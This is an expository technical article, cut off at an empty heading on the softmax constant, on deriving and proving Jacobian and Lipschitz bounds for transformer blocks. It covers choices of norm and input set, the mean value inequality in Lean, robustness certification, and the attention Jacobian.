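# Proving Jacobian and Lipschitz bounds for transformer layers

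## What Jacobian and Lipschitz bounds say about a transformer layer

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It represents a text as a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word), and passes the sequence through a stack of layers that have the same form but different weights. A Lipschitz bound for such a layer is a number $L$ such that any two inputs a distance $r$ apart produce outputs at most $Lr$ apart. Because the bound also covers untested inputs, it can support guarantees, such as that a small disturbance leaves a classification unchanged or that the error from an approximation in an early layer is still small at the end of the stack. $L$ is usually derived from the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the layer's outputs with respect to its inputs.

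### The layer

Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the token vectors that enter a layer, each with $d$ entries, and let $X$ stand for the whole sequence. The layer, or block, applies attention and then a small feed-forward network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP):

$$X' = X + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}(X)), \qquad Y = X' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(X')).$$

The terms $X$ and $X'$ that bypass the two sublayers are the residual connections. This is a pre-normalisation block because it normalises the input of each sublayer, whereas the original transformer normalised after each addition. In *The Transformer Cookbook*, Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025) call pre-normalisation the current standard and attribute the switch to exploding gradients, which made the older form unstable to train. With pre-normalisation, however, the hidden vectors can grow from layer to layer. *Stability of Transformers under Layer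 Normalization* (2025) describes a newer arrangement, Peri-LN, that normalises both the input and the output of each sublayer.

Normalisation rescales each token vector separately. LayerNorm subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta .$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and the small constant $\epsilon>0$ keeps the denominator away from zero. RMSNorm, common in recent language models, does not subtract the mean or add $\beta$, and it divides by $\sqrt{|x|^2/d+\epsilon}$, where $|x|$ is the Euclidean length of $x$.

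Attention is the only part of the block in which tokens influence one another. Write $u_i$ for the normalised vector at position $i$. Learned matrices turn it into a query $q_i = W_Q u_i$, a key $k_i = W_K u_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V u_i$. The layer then computes scores, converts each row of scores into weights with the softmax function, and averages the values with those weights:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad c_i = W_O\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j ,$$

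where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The weights in a row are positive and add up to 1. Models that generate text also apply a causal mask, so that position $i$ draws only on positions $j \le i$. In practice a layer runs several such heads side by side, each with its own matrices, and adds up their outputs.

The MLP acts on each token separately. The plain version computes $W_2\,\varphi(W_1u+b_1)+b_2$, where $\varphi$ is an activation function such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)=\max(0,t)$. Many newer models use a gated version, SwiGLU, which computes $W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}u)\odot W_{\text{up}}u\big)$ with $\mathrm{SiLU}(t)=t/(1+e^{-t})$.

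### Jacobian, operator norm, Lipschitz constant

If an input $X$ changes by a small amount $\delta$, the output changes to first order by $J(X)\delta$, where $J(X)$ is the Jacobian at $X$. For $n$ tokens of dimension $d$, a block maps $nd$ numbers to $nd$ numbers, so its Jacobian is an $nd \times nd$ matrix. In GPT-2 small, where $d=768$, this matrix has almost six billion entries for a text of 100 tokens. In *How Smooth Is Attention?*, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024) therefore never write out the attention Jacobian and work only with its products with vectors.

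The operator norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. A small linear map shows how it behaves:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The map $x\mapsto Ax$ with $A=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix}$ has Jacobian $A$ at every input. It sends $(1,0)$ to $(3,4)$, a stretch by 5, and $(1,-1)$ to $(3,-1)$, a stretch by $\sqrt5\approx2.24$. It sends $(1,1)$ to $(3,9)$, a stretch by $\sqrt{45}\approx6.71$, which is the largest in any direction. The operator norm for Euclidean length, called the spectral norm, is therefore 6.71, and this is also the map's Lipschitz constant. The eigenvalues of $A$ are 3 and 5, so even the larger one underestimates this constant. If we instead measure vectors by their largest entry in absolute value, $(1,1)$ has size 1 and its image has size 9, and the operator norm becomes 9, so a bound is hard to interpret without knowing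 which norms it uses.

For a nonlinear layer $f$ the stretch varies from input to input. The local Lipschitz constant at $X$ is $\|J(X)\|$. The Lipschitz constant on a set $S$ compares all pairs of distinct inputs in the set:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f;S)=\sup_{X\neq Y\in S}\frac{\|f(X)-f(Y)\|}{\|X-Y\|}.$$

A bound $\|J\|\le L$ throughout $S$ implies $\mathrm{Lip}(f;S)\le L$ if $S$ is convex, meaning that it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. The small changes in $f$ along the segment from $X$ to $Y$ are each at most $L$ times the step, so they add up to at most $L$ times the segment's length. Castin and colleagues state the corresponding lemma for connected open sets, but connectedness is not enough. A counterexample is the angle $f$ around the centre of the flat ring between radius 1 and radius 2, cut along one ray. The gradient of $f$ has norm at most 1, yet two points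 on either side of the cut can be arbitrarily close while their angles differ by nearly $2\pi$.

Dot-product attention on its own has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, so any Lipschitz bound for it has to be restricted to a specified set of inputs. The whole block defined above has a finite constant over all inputs for any fixed number of tokens. Its normalisation is Lipschitz because $\epsilon>0$, and it passes only vectors of bounded length to attention and the MLP, which are both Lipschitz on bounded sets. Restricting the block's inputs is still worthwhile because it can lower the constant and never raises it.

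Nearly every hand derivation uses two rules for Lipschitz constants. If $f$ and $g$ have constants $L_1$ and $L_2$, their composition has a constant of at most $L_1L_2$, and their sum has a constant of at most $L_1+L_2$. A residual connection thus adds 1 to the bound, since the identity map has constant 1. Both rules can overestimate the true constant. For the matrix $A$ above, $I+A$ has spectral norm 7.62, while the sum rule gives 7.71.

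### Two uses of a bound

A classifier computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. The margin at an input is the top score minus the score of the nearest rival. Suppose that $L$ bounds the Lipschitz constant of this difference as a function of the input. A disturbance of size at most $e$ can then lower the margin by at most $Le$, so the classification is safe within radius $e$ whenever

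$$\text{margin} > L\,e .$$

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, runs this check once for every rival class. Suppose the top class scores 4.1 and a rival scores 2.6, so the margin is 1.5, and $L=5$. At $e=0.2$ the margin can fall by at most $Le=1.0$, so the top class stays ahead. At $e=0.4$ the bound allows a fall of 2.0, so the check fails, although the classification may still be safe.

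Often $L$ bounds how far the whole score vector moves in Euclidean length, rather than how much the difference between two scores changes. One score can then fall while the other rises, and the margin can change by as much as $\sqrt2\,Le$. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) states the check with this factor. For inputs and scores measured in an $\ell_p$ norm, *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the certified radius as the margin divided by $2^{1/q}L$, where $1/p+1/q=1$. In the example, the factor $\sqrt2$ reduces the radius from 0.30 to 0.21, so omitting it overstates the radius by 41 per cent. Brau and colleagues also point out that such a certificate guarantees a stable prediction, not a correct one, so a model that is confidently wrong at an input stays wrong throughout the certified ball.

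For a transformer, the $L$ in the margin check must be a Lipschitz bound for the entire computation from the disturbance to the scores. A bound for a single layer is one factor of $L$.

The other use concerns errors that arise inside the network. Suppose an engineer replaces each block $B_i$ by an approximation $\hat B_i$, perhaps with pruned weights, and that the two differ by at most $\varepsilon_i$ on any input. If the hidden states of the two stacks differ by $\delta_i$ on entering block $i$, then on leaving it they differ by

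$$\delta_{i+1}\le \varepsilon_i + L_i\,\delta_i ,$$

the fresh error plus the inherited error, stretched by at most the block's Lipschitz constant $L_i$. Starting from $\delta_0=0$ and working through all $N$ blocks gives

$$\|\hat F(x)-F(x)\|\le\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\varepsilon_i\prod_{j=i+1}^{N-1}L_j ,$$

where $F$ and $\hat F$ are the full stacks. Each block's error is multiplied by the constants of all later blocks. Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, proves this formula in the proof assistant Lean and applies it to replacement blocks for small language models. How much the formula is worth depends on the constants. With twelve blocks and an error of 0.01 in each, constants of 1 give a total of at most 0.12, and constants of 2 give about 41. There is also a condition on the $\varepsilon_i$ that is easy to miss: they have to hold at the hidden states that the approximate stack produces, which the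 original stack may never visit.

### Measured, computed and proved

A number describing a layer's sensitivity can be a measurement on samples, a bound computed by a program, or a bound stated in a theorem that a proof assistant has checked. Papers sometimes call all three "Lipschitz", although they support quite different conclusions.

In a typical measurement, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, used recorded activations from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to estimate the spectral norms of the Jacobians of its attention and MLP sublayers. The norms were above 1 at every layer. Basu, Basu and Deb (2026), in *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, perturbed the hidden state and measured the ratio of the relative error after each layer to the relative error before it. The ratio never exceeded 0.96 in GPT-2 Small, but it reached 2.05 in the last layer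 of GPT-2 Medium. The two papers' results are compatible because a spectral norm measures amplification in the worst direction, while Basu and colleagues tracked the particular errors they introduced.

Basu and colleagues also report the ratio of a hidden state's length after a layer to its length before, and they state that this ratio is not a Lipschitz constant. For example, RMSNorm without $\epsilon$ and $\gamma$ always produces an output of length $\sqrt d$, so the output length does not measure sensitivity to the input. Its Jacobian has spectral norm $\sqrt d/|x|$, which grows without limit as $x$ approaches zero.

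A computed bound is a claim about every input in a set, for one particular choice of weights. Murray's certifier, for example, derives a constant from the weight matrices and then checks a whole test set, taking milliseconds per input. The claim's reliability depends on the mathematics behind the method and on the program that carries it out, including how the program handles rounding.

A proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq is a program in which a person writes definitions, a theorem and a proof in a formal language. It accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results already established. An accepted proof shows that the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, but does not establish whether a given trained network meets them.

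That gap appears in all three projects that use one. Basu and colleagues proved twelve theorems in Lean about linear maps and general rules for composing errors, but for a real transformer they use measured length ratios as the growth factors. Andric distinguishes the certificates, which record errors on a chosen set of prompts, from the composition theorem, which holds for all inputs if its Lipschitz assumptions do. Murray checked the theory of the certification method in Rocq, but the certifier that produced the experimental results is a separate, unverified Python program.

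### Estimates from below and bounds from above

The Lipschitz constant on a set is a supremum over pairs of inputs. Any pair that someone actually tries contributes one ratio to that supremum, and so the largest ratio found can only be too small. The same goes for Jacobian norms at sampled points in the interior of the set. *Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026) places the true constant $C$ of a network in a chain of this kind:

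$$C_{\text{lower}}\le C\le\prod_i L_i ,$$

with an estimate from gradients at specific points on the left and the product of the layers' constants on the right.

Suppose a paper claims that a layer's Lipschitz constant is at most 3 on some set. One pair of inputs in the set with a ratio of 3.2 refutes the claim, unless rounding error could explain the excess. A million pairs with ratios below 3 would not prove it, because another pair might exceed 3. A targeted search, such as gradient ascent on the Jacobian norm, often finds larger ratios than random sampling, but it still doesn't check every input in the set.

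The same asymmetry arises when computing a single norm. Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix and its transpose, which turns the vector towards the direction of greatest stretch. For the matrix $A$ above, starting from $(1,0)$, the estimates are 5, then 6.67, rising towards 6.708. Each estimate is the factor by which $A$ stretches an actual vector, so it cannot exceed the spectral norm. Gram iteration starts from $A^\top A$, squares it repeatedly and takes the matching root of the result's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries). This gives values that are never below the spectral norm, which is why Murray uses it. For $A$, they are 6.729 and then 6.7083. Jaca and colleagues used power iteration for attention, as did Castin and colleagues, so their figures may be too low for two reasons: power iteration can underestimate the norm at each input,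 and a larger norm may occur at an input they didn't try. An estimate above 1 still rules out the claim that the sublayer is 1-Lipschitz around that input.

A measured lower bound can also show that a proven upper bound is nearly tight. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/2 in every $\ell_p$ norm, and tests this bound on attention scores from two language models. On one of the two sets of prompts, the largest ratios of output change to input change were 0.4995 for Qwen3 and 0.4999 for GPT-2. The constant therefore can't be below 0.4999, though measurements alone couldn't rule out a value above 1/2.

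Ordinary inputs do not always show how large the Lipschitz constant can get. When Castin and colleagues fed text of up to 100 tokens to attention layers of BERT, an older language model, the local Lipschitz constant grew roughly like $n^{1/4}$ with the number of tokens $n$. On inputs that they constructed from the eigenvectors of the attention matrices, it grew like $\sqrt n$, the rate in their proven upper bound. At 10,000 tokens the two rates differ by a factor of ten, ignoring constant factors. They report that searching for bad inputs by gradient ascent gave poor results because the objective is highly non-convex, so they used theory to construct them instead.

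Upper bounds have the opposite problem of being too large to use. For an ordinary image classifier trained without a Lipschitz penalty, Tsuzuku and colleagues computed a bound about 40 times the largest gradient they could find. The true constant lies between the two, but we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from a loose bound and how much from an incomplete search.

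## Stating the bound: function, norm and input set

A Lipschitz bound holds for a particular function, with a given norm on its inputs, a given norm on its outputs, and a given set of inputs (the input set). Changing any of these can change the bound by a large factor, and two papers that bound "self-attention" often differ in at least one of them.

### The function

Castin and colleagues prove their main theorems for a single attention head without its output matrix. To pass to a layer with $H$ heads they use the rule

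$$\mathrm{Lip}(\text{all heads})\le\sum_{h=1}^{H}\|W_O^{(h)}\|\;\mathrm{Lip}(\text{head }h),$$

where $W_O^{(h)}$ is the output matrix of head $h$. Twelve heads with constants of 1 and output matrices of norm 1 thus give the layer a bound of 12, and the residual connection makes it 13. A small constant for one head is therefore no evidence of a small constant for the whole sublayer.

Normalisation is easier to overlook. RMSNorm without $\epsilon$ divides a token vector by its length and multiplies the result by fixed weights. Castin and colleagues fold those weights into the attention matrices, leaving attention applied to the unit vectors $x_i/|x_i|$, and propose to bound the combined map with their attention bound for tokens of length at most 1. This omits the derivative of $x\mapsto x/|x|$, whose norm is $1/|x|$. The bound still holds when every token has length at least 1, because dividing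 by the length then never increases the distance between two vectors. For tokens of length 0.01, however, the combined map's sensitivity can be up to 100 times the attention bound.

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) omits normalisation from its transformer layer for simplicity. Unlike the pre-normalisation block, this layer has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

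*Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm* (2024) proves a Lipschitz constant of 1 for a variant of attention that divides the scores by $d_k$ instead of $\sqrt{d_k}$, which makes them eight times smaller when $d_k=64$. The result holds when no query, key or value has an RMS norm (its Euclidean length divided by the square root of its dimension) above 1. It treats queries, keys and values as three separate inputs and adds up the changes in the three. Self-attention computes all three from one sequence, so a single change in that sequence can count three times, and the constant becomes 3. The paper multiplies the attention output by 1/3 to bring the constant back to 1, as do Newhouse, Hess and colleagues in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025).

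The sequence length $n$ is also part of the function. The difference $X-Y$ is only defined for sequences of equal length, so a Lipschitz bound covers replacing a token but not inserting or deleting one. With a causal mask, a bound for $n$ tokens also covers shorter sequences. We can append the same tokens to two shorter sequences to reach length $n$, choosing them so that both extended sequences are in the input set. The appended tokens add nothing to the distance between the inputs, and the mask prevents them from affecting the earlier outputs. Without a mask, they would change the attention weights at every position, so this argument fails.

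### Norms over a sequence

Two norms for a sequence of token vectors are common, the Frobenius norm and the largest token norm:

$$\|X\|_F=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n|x_i|^2\Big)^{1/2},\qquad \|X\|_{\max}=\max_i|x_i| .$$

The two norms satisfy $\|X\|_{\max}\le\|X\|_F\le\sqrt n\,\|X\|_{\max}$. If a function has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$ when one of these norms is used for both inputs and outputs, its constant in the other norm is at most $\sqrt n\,L$. For 1,024 tokens, converting in either direction multiplies the bound by 32.

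A map's Lipschitz constants in the largest token norm and the Frobenius norm can differ by a factor of $\sqrt n$. Suppose every position attends only to the first token and copies it, so that $(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ becomes $(x_1,\dots,x_1)$. If $x_1$ moves by 1, all $n$ outputs move by 1, so the constant is 1 in the largest token norm and $\sqrt n$ in the Frobenius norm. The constants are swapped for the map that puts $(x_1+\dots+x_n)/\sqrt n$ in the first position and zeros elsewhere.

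Attention with fixed weights can't act like the second map, because the weights in each row add up to 1. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) states as a lemma that averaging with such weights never increases the largest token norm. A factor of $\sqrt n$ in a Frobenius bound for attention can thus come from the choice of norm alone. The attention bound of Newhouse and colleagues uses the largest token norm and does not contain $n$.

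The norm should depend on how the bound will be used. If two prompts differ in $m$ tokens, then $\|X-Y\|_F\le\sqrt m\,\|X-Y\|_{\max}$, so the two norms agree when a single token is replaced. The change in the output at the last position is at most the Frobenius norm of the change in the whole output. If only that position matters, a Frobenius bound $L$ therefore limits the effect of one replacement of size $\delta$ to $L\delta$, with no factor of $\sqrt n$. The factor is avoided only where the replacement enters, since many positions may differ after one attention layer.

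Many papers measure tokens by their RMS norm and take the largest over the sequence, which is $\|X\|_{\max}/\sqrt d$. For a whole block this leaves the Lipschitz constant unchanged, because inputs and outputs have the same width $d$ and the factors cancel. They don't cancel for a single weight matrix $W$ from width $d_{\text{in}}$ to width $d_{\text{out}}$:

$$\|W\|_{\text{RMS}\to\text{RMS}}=\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}/d_{\text{out}}}\;\|W\|_2 .$$

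A matrix that maps 768 dimensions to 3,072 and has spectral norm 2 has an RMS operator norm of 1. The radius of an input set also depends on the choice of norm, since a 768-dimensional vector with RMS norm 1 has Euclidean length 27.7.

Some papers prove a separate bound for each norm instead of converting between norms. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) does this for a modified attention that scores tokens by their distance instead of a dot product. It gives one bound for the $\ell_2$ norm and another for the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which takes the largest single entry. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the $\ell_2$ bound grows like $\sqrt n\log n$.

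### The input set

| Input set | Convex? | What a bound on it covers |
|---|---|---|
| All sequences of $n$ vectors | Yes | Every input of that length |
| Product of token balls, $\lvert x_i\rvert\le R$ for every $i$ | Yes | Every normalised sequence, if $R$ is large enough |
| Small ball around one prompt | Yes | Small changes to that prompt's vectors |
| Finite list of token substitutions | No | The listed edits and their combinations |
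| Recorded activations | No | The recorded states only |

The word "ball" needs a definition because papers use it for different input sets. Castin and colleagues use it for a product of token balls, in which each token has length at most $R$. Meyer and colleagues restate the same bound for a ball in the norm of the whole sequence. With the Frobenius norm, the ball $\|X\|_F<r$ lies inside the product of token balls of radius $r$, so the restated bound is true but covers far fewer inputs. To include every sequence of 1,024 tokens of length $R$, the whole-sequence ball needs a radius greater than $32R$. The leading term of the bound grows with the square of the radius, so using this radius would make that term about 1,024 times larger.

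For a small ball around one prompt, a paper may instead report a displacement bound, which limits how far the output can move from its value at the centre. A Lipschitz bound $L$ on a ball of radius $r$ implies a displacement bound of $Lr$, but a displacement bound does not imply a Lipschitz bound. For example, $f(t)=0.01\sin(1000t)$ never moves more than 0.01 from its value at $t=0$, yet its slope there is 10. A displacement bound is enough to show that a classification stays the same throughout the ball, but not to apply the error formula for a stack of approximate blocks, because that formula compares two hidden states that may both lie away from the centre.

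Token substitutions are closer to what someone can do to a text. With ten editable positions and five alternatives at each, there are $6^{10}$ variants, about 60 million, including the original. For a small model, a program could check all of them without using the Jacobian. A proof that uses the Jacobian has to bound it on a convex set containing the variants, for instance by allowing every weighted average of the permitted vectors at each position. Most of these averages correspond to no word, so the resulting constant may be larger than the text edits require. Meyer and colleagues remark that restricting inputs to a bounded set is a minor limitation in practice because the real input space is finite. Some ball does contain all of these inputs, but a bound on that ball also has to cover all the points between them, so it too may be larger than the texts require.

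In a stack, a later layer's input set depends on what the earlier layers can produce. Newhouse and colleagues therefore start with the embeddings, the token vectors at the bottom of the stack, and limit their RMS norm to 1. They then bound the token norms at every layer before computing the Lipschitz constants. When they call a model 10-Lipschitz, the derivation supports that number only for embeddings of RMS norm at most 1, although their definition of a Lipschitz bound refers to all inputs.

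### From the Jacobian to a Lipschitz bound

Let $S$ be a convex input set, and suppose that $f$ has a continuous derivative on an open set containing $S$ and that $\|J(Z)\|\le L$ for every $Z$ in $S$. For two inputs $X$ and $Y$ in $S$, the point $X+t(Y-X)$ moves along the straight segment from $X$ to $Y$ as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, the output moves at the rate $J(X+t(Y-X))\,(Y-X)$, so

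$$f(Y)-f(X)=\int_0^1 J\big(X+t(Y-X)\big)\,(Y-X)\,dt .$$

Convexity keeps the whole segment inside $S$, where the Jacobian stretches $Y-X$ by at most $L$. The norm of an integral is at most the integral of the norm, which gives

$$\|f(Y)-f(X)\|\le\int_0^1 L\,\|Y-X\|\,dt=L\,\|Y-X\| .$$

This is the mean value inequality, which holds for any input and output norms as long as $\|J\|$ is the operator norm for the same pair.

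This proof fails without convexity, as the earlier example shows. There, $f$ is the angle on the open ring between radius 1 and radius 2, slit along one ray. Two points at distance 1.5 from the centre, with angles 0.01 and $2\pi-0.01$, are 0.03 apart, but their angles differ by 6.26, which is about 209 times the distance between them. The segment between them crosses the slit, where $f$ is not defined, so the integral above doesn't exist.

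Along any path in $S$, the output changes by at most $L$ times the path's length, which gives a weaker rule for non-convex sets. If any two points of $S$ are joined by a path in $S$ at most $\kappa$ times as long as the straight-line distance between them, the Lipschitz constant on $S$ is at most $\kappa L$. No finite $\kappa$ works for the slit ring, because two points on opposite sides of the slit can be arbitrarily close, while any path between them inside the ring has to go almost all the way round.

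The slit ring is also a counterexample to Castin and colleagues' Lemma 3.1 as worded, because the lemma equates the Lipschitz constant on any "open and connected" set with the supremum of the Jacobian's norm. Their attention bounds are unaffected, because they apply the lemma to products of balls, which are convex. A more general lemma in their appendix correctly requires that any two points be joined by a geodesic, a path along which distance grows in proportion to time. In Euclidean space with the ordinary distance, such a path must be a straight segment, so the condition is equivalent to convexity.

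The other half of the equality depends on the input set being open. On the unit sphere, the function $|x|^2$ is constant, so its Lipschitz constant there is 0, although its gradient has norm 2 everywhere on the sphere. The gradient points outwards, and nearby points on the sphere do not differ in that direction to first order. A large Jacobian norm at a point therefore refutes a Lipschitz claim only if the input set contains a ball around that point.

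For a machine-checked proof in Lean, the inequality is available in Mathlib's *The mean value inequality and equalities*, a file in Lean's main library of formalised mathematics. With $E$ and $G$ as real normed spaces, $f$ a function from $E$ to $G$ and $L$ a real number, its use looks like this:

```lean
example (hS : Convex ℝ S) (hf : ∀ X ∈ S, DifferentiableAt ℝ f X)
    (hJ : ∀ X ∈ S, ‖fderiv ℝ f X‖ ≤ L) (hX : X ∈ S) (hY : Y ∈ S) :
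    ‖f Y - f X‖ ≤ L * ‖Y - X‖ :=
  hS.norm_image_sub_le_of_norm_fderiv_le hf hJ hX hY
```

The term `fderiv ℝ f X` is the Jacobian as a linear map, and `hS` is the assumption that $S$ is convex. The derivative need not be continuous. Lean takes the norm from the type of $E$, so a reader has to check that type to see which norm the theorem uses. The type `Fin n → EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin d)` is a natural way to write a sequence of $n$ token vectors, but its norm is the largest token norm, not the Frobenius norm. The same file contains a theorem for connected open sets, but it assumes that the derivative is zero and concludes that the function is constant. This agrees with the path argument, since zero times any path length is zero.

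Mathlib also has a theorem for a Jacobian known only at one point. If the derivative is continuous at that point and its norm there is below $K$, then $f$ is $K$-Lipschitz on some neighbourhood of the point. The theorem gives no radius, so a Jacobian norm computed at one prompt does not establish a Lipschitz bound on any particular ball around that prompt.

The proof above doesn't cover MLPs that use ReLU, because ReLU has no derivative at 0. For functions on an interval, Mathlib has versions of the mean value inequality that need only a right-hand derivative at each point, so they allow kinks. Applying one along the segment from $X$ to $Y$ gives the same Lipschitz bound for a ReLU MLP if $L$ bounds the Jacobian norm of every linear piece that meets $S$.

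### Normalised tokens

RMSNorm without $\epsilon$ puts every token on an ellipsoid, or on a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$ if all entries of $\gamma$ are 1. Neither surface is convex, since the segment between two of its points runs through the interior. A Jacobian bound on the surface alone is therefore not enough for the mean value inequality.

The usual remedy is to bound the attention Jacobian on a ball that contains the surface. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* proves that a token leaving LayerNorm has an RMS norm of at most $\|\gamma\|_\infty+\|\beta\|_\infty$, the largest entries of $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in absolute value. All normalised tokens thus lie in the ball of radius

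$$R=\sqrt d\,\big(\|\gamma\|_\infty+\|\beta\|_\infty\big).$$

When $\epsilon$ is positive and all entries of $\gamma$ equal 1, the possible outputs of RMSNorm fill the open ball of radius $\sqrt d$, so the ball is less of a compromise than when $\epsilon = 0$. RMSNorm rescales a token $x$ to length $|x|/\sqrt{|x|^2/d+\epsilon}$, which takes every value from 0 up to, but not including, $\sqrt d$. Ordinary tokens still end up very close to the ball's surface, because $\epsilon$ is tiny compared with $|x|^2/d$.

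One could also stay on the sphere and use the path rule. The shorter great-circle arc between two points is at most $\pi/2$ times as long as the straight line between them, so a Jacobian bound $L$ on the sphere gives a Lipschitz bound of $\pi L/2 \approx 1.57L$ there. This is rarely worth doing for a hand-derived bound, because the derivation usually assumes only that tokens have length at most $R$, so it already covers the ball.

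The radius also affects how to interpret experiments. Castin and colleagues give a typical token length of 27.7 for a randomly initialised GPT-2, which is $\sqrt{768}$, the radius when $\gamma$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0. The local Lipschitz constant of this model grew like $\sqrt n$ only when they constructed tokens with a scale of 100, and it grew more slowly at smaller scales. Normalisation cannot produce tokens that large with those values of $\gamma$ and $\beta$. For their two BERT models they used scales of 15.5 and 21.5, close to the average for real text, so the growth they measured there is more relevant to the model in use. In pretrained GPT-2 they saw growth that could be even faster than $\sqrt n$, apparently because token lengths after LayerNorm were correlated with the length of the text. This doesn't contradict their upper bound, which holds $R$ fixed while $n$ grows.

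Instead of using a ball of normalised tokens, one can treat normalisation and attention as one function and choose a convex set of unnormalised inputs. The set of all inputs is convex, but the Jacobian of RMSNorm has norm $1/\sqrt\epsilon$ at $x=0$ (again with $\gamma=1$), which is 316 for $\epsilon=10^{-5}$. A small region around a prompt avoids this large norm. If each token has length 20 and may move by at most 1, its length is always at least 19, and for $d=768$ the norm of the RMSNorm Jacobian is at most $27.7/19\approx1.46$.

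Li, You and Huang (2026) state such a condition in full in *ROAD*. They train an image generator against a critic that ends in small transformer networks, and bound the map from each network's input tokens to its output scores. Their attention divides queries and keys by their lengths, and the bound holds on any convex region where those lengths stay above a fixed minimum.

Convexity and a minimum length are hard to combine on a large region. The vectors of length at least $c$ do not form a convex set, since the segment from $v$ to $-v$ passes through zero, and a convex set of such vectors has to lie entirely on one side of the origin. For the division by length alone, a direct comparison of two vectors avoids the problem. If $u$ and $v$ both have length at least $c$, then

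$$\left|\frac{u}{|u|}-\frac{v}{|v|}\right|\le\frac{|u-v|}{c},$$

wherever the segment between them runs. A proof can use this inequality for the normalisation step and the mean value inequality on a ball for the attention step that follows, and then multiply the two constants.

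## Bounding self-attention by derivation

### The Jacobian of one head

Take a single attention head without its output matrix, and let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ now stand for the tokens that enter it, after normalisation. With $A=W_K^\top W_Q/\sqrt{d_k}$ (a $d\times d$ matrix, not the small example called $A$ earlier), the scores are $s_{ij}=x_j^\top A\,x_i$. The output at position $i$ is

$$f_i(X)=W_V\,m_i,\qquad m_i=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}x_j ,$$

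where $m_i$ is the average of the tokens under the attention weights of position $i$.

Suppose every token $x_j$ moves by a small $\delta_j$. By the product rule, the first-order change in $m_i$ is

$$dm_i=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}\,\delta_j+\sum_j d\alpha_{ij}\,x_j .$$

The first sum passes through the values, with the weights held fixed. The second passes through the softmax, whose derivative is $d\alpha_{ij}=\alpha_{ij}\big(ds_{ij}-\sum_l\alpha_{il}\,ds_{il}\big)$. A weight therefore rises only if its score rises by more than the weighted average of the row. Inserting this turns the second sum into $\sum_j\alpha_{ij}(x_j-m_i)\,ds_{ij}$. A score changes both when the token attended to moves and when the attending token moves, so $ds_{ij}=(Ax_i)\cdot\delta_j+x_j\cdot A\delta_i$. Altogether,

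$$(J\delta)_i=W_V\Big[\underbrace{\sum_j\alpha_{ij}\delta_j}_{\text{value term}}+\underbrace{\sum_j\alpha_{ij}(x_j-m_i)\,\big(Ax_i\cdot\delta_j\big)}_{\text{key term}}+\underbrace{C_iA\,\delta_i}_{\text{query term}}\Big],$$

where $C_i=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}(x_j-m_i)(x_j-m_i)^\top$ is the covariance matrix of the tokens under the weights of position $i$. Castin and colleagues give the same formula. With a causal mask, the sums run over $j\le i$ only.

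The key and query terms vanish when position $i$ puts all its weight on one token or when all tokens are equal. They are large when the weight is split between tokens that are far apart. Models such as BERT and GPT-2 add bias vectors to queries, keys and values. A key bias adds the same amount to every score in a row, which leaves the softmax output unchanged, and a value bias shifts the attention output by a constant. Only the query bias $b_Q$ changes the Jacobian, by replacing $Ax_i$ in the key term with $Ax_i+W_K^\top b_Q/\sqrt{d_k}$.

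### Why there is no bound over all inputs

The query term grows with the square of the tokens' spread. Take three scalar tokens $0,t,-t$ and set all weights to 1. The first token is 0, so its scores are all 0 and its attention is uniform, whatever $t$ is. The average $m_1$ is then 0 and the variance is $2t^2/3$. The value term contributes $1/3$ to the derivative of the first output in the first token, the key term contributes nothing because $x_1=0$, and the query term contributes the variance:

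$$\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x_1}=\frac13+\frac{2t^2}{3}.$$

This is 1 at $t=1$ and 67 at $t=10$, and it grows without bound as $t$ increases. Finite changes are also amplified. At $t=10$, moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 moves the first output from 0 to 5.76, because the weights on $10$ and $-10$ change from one third each to 0.66 and 0.09.

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* proves in this way that dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant in any $\ell_p$ norm. As in the scalar case, a vector token at zero attends uniformly, and the Jacobian then contains the sample variance of the other tokens, which can be arbitrarily large. Adding biases doesn't make the constant finite. The theorem requires weights that don't cancel, since two identical heads with opposite output matrices add up to the zero map. The paper replaces dot-product attention with the distance-based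 attention mentioned earlier. The alternative is to keep the dot product and bound the norm of each token.

### The softmax constant

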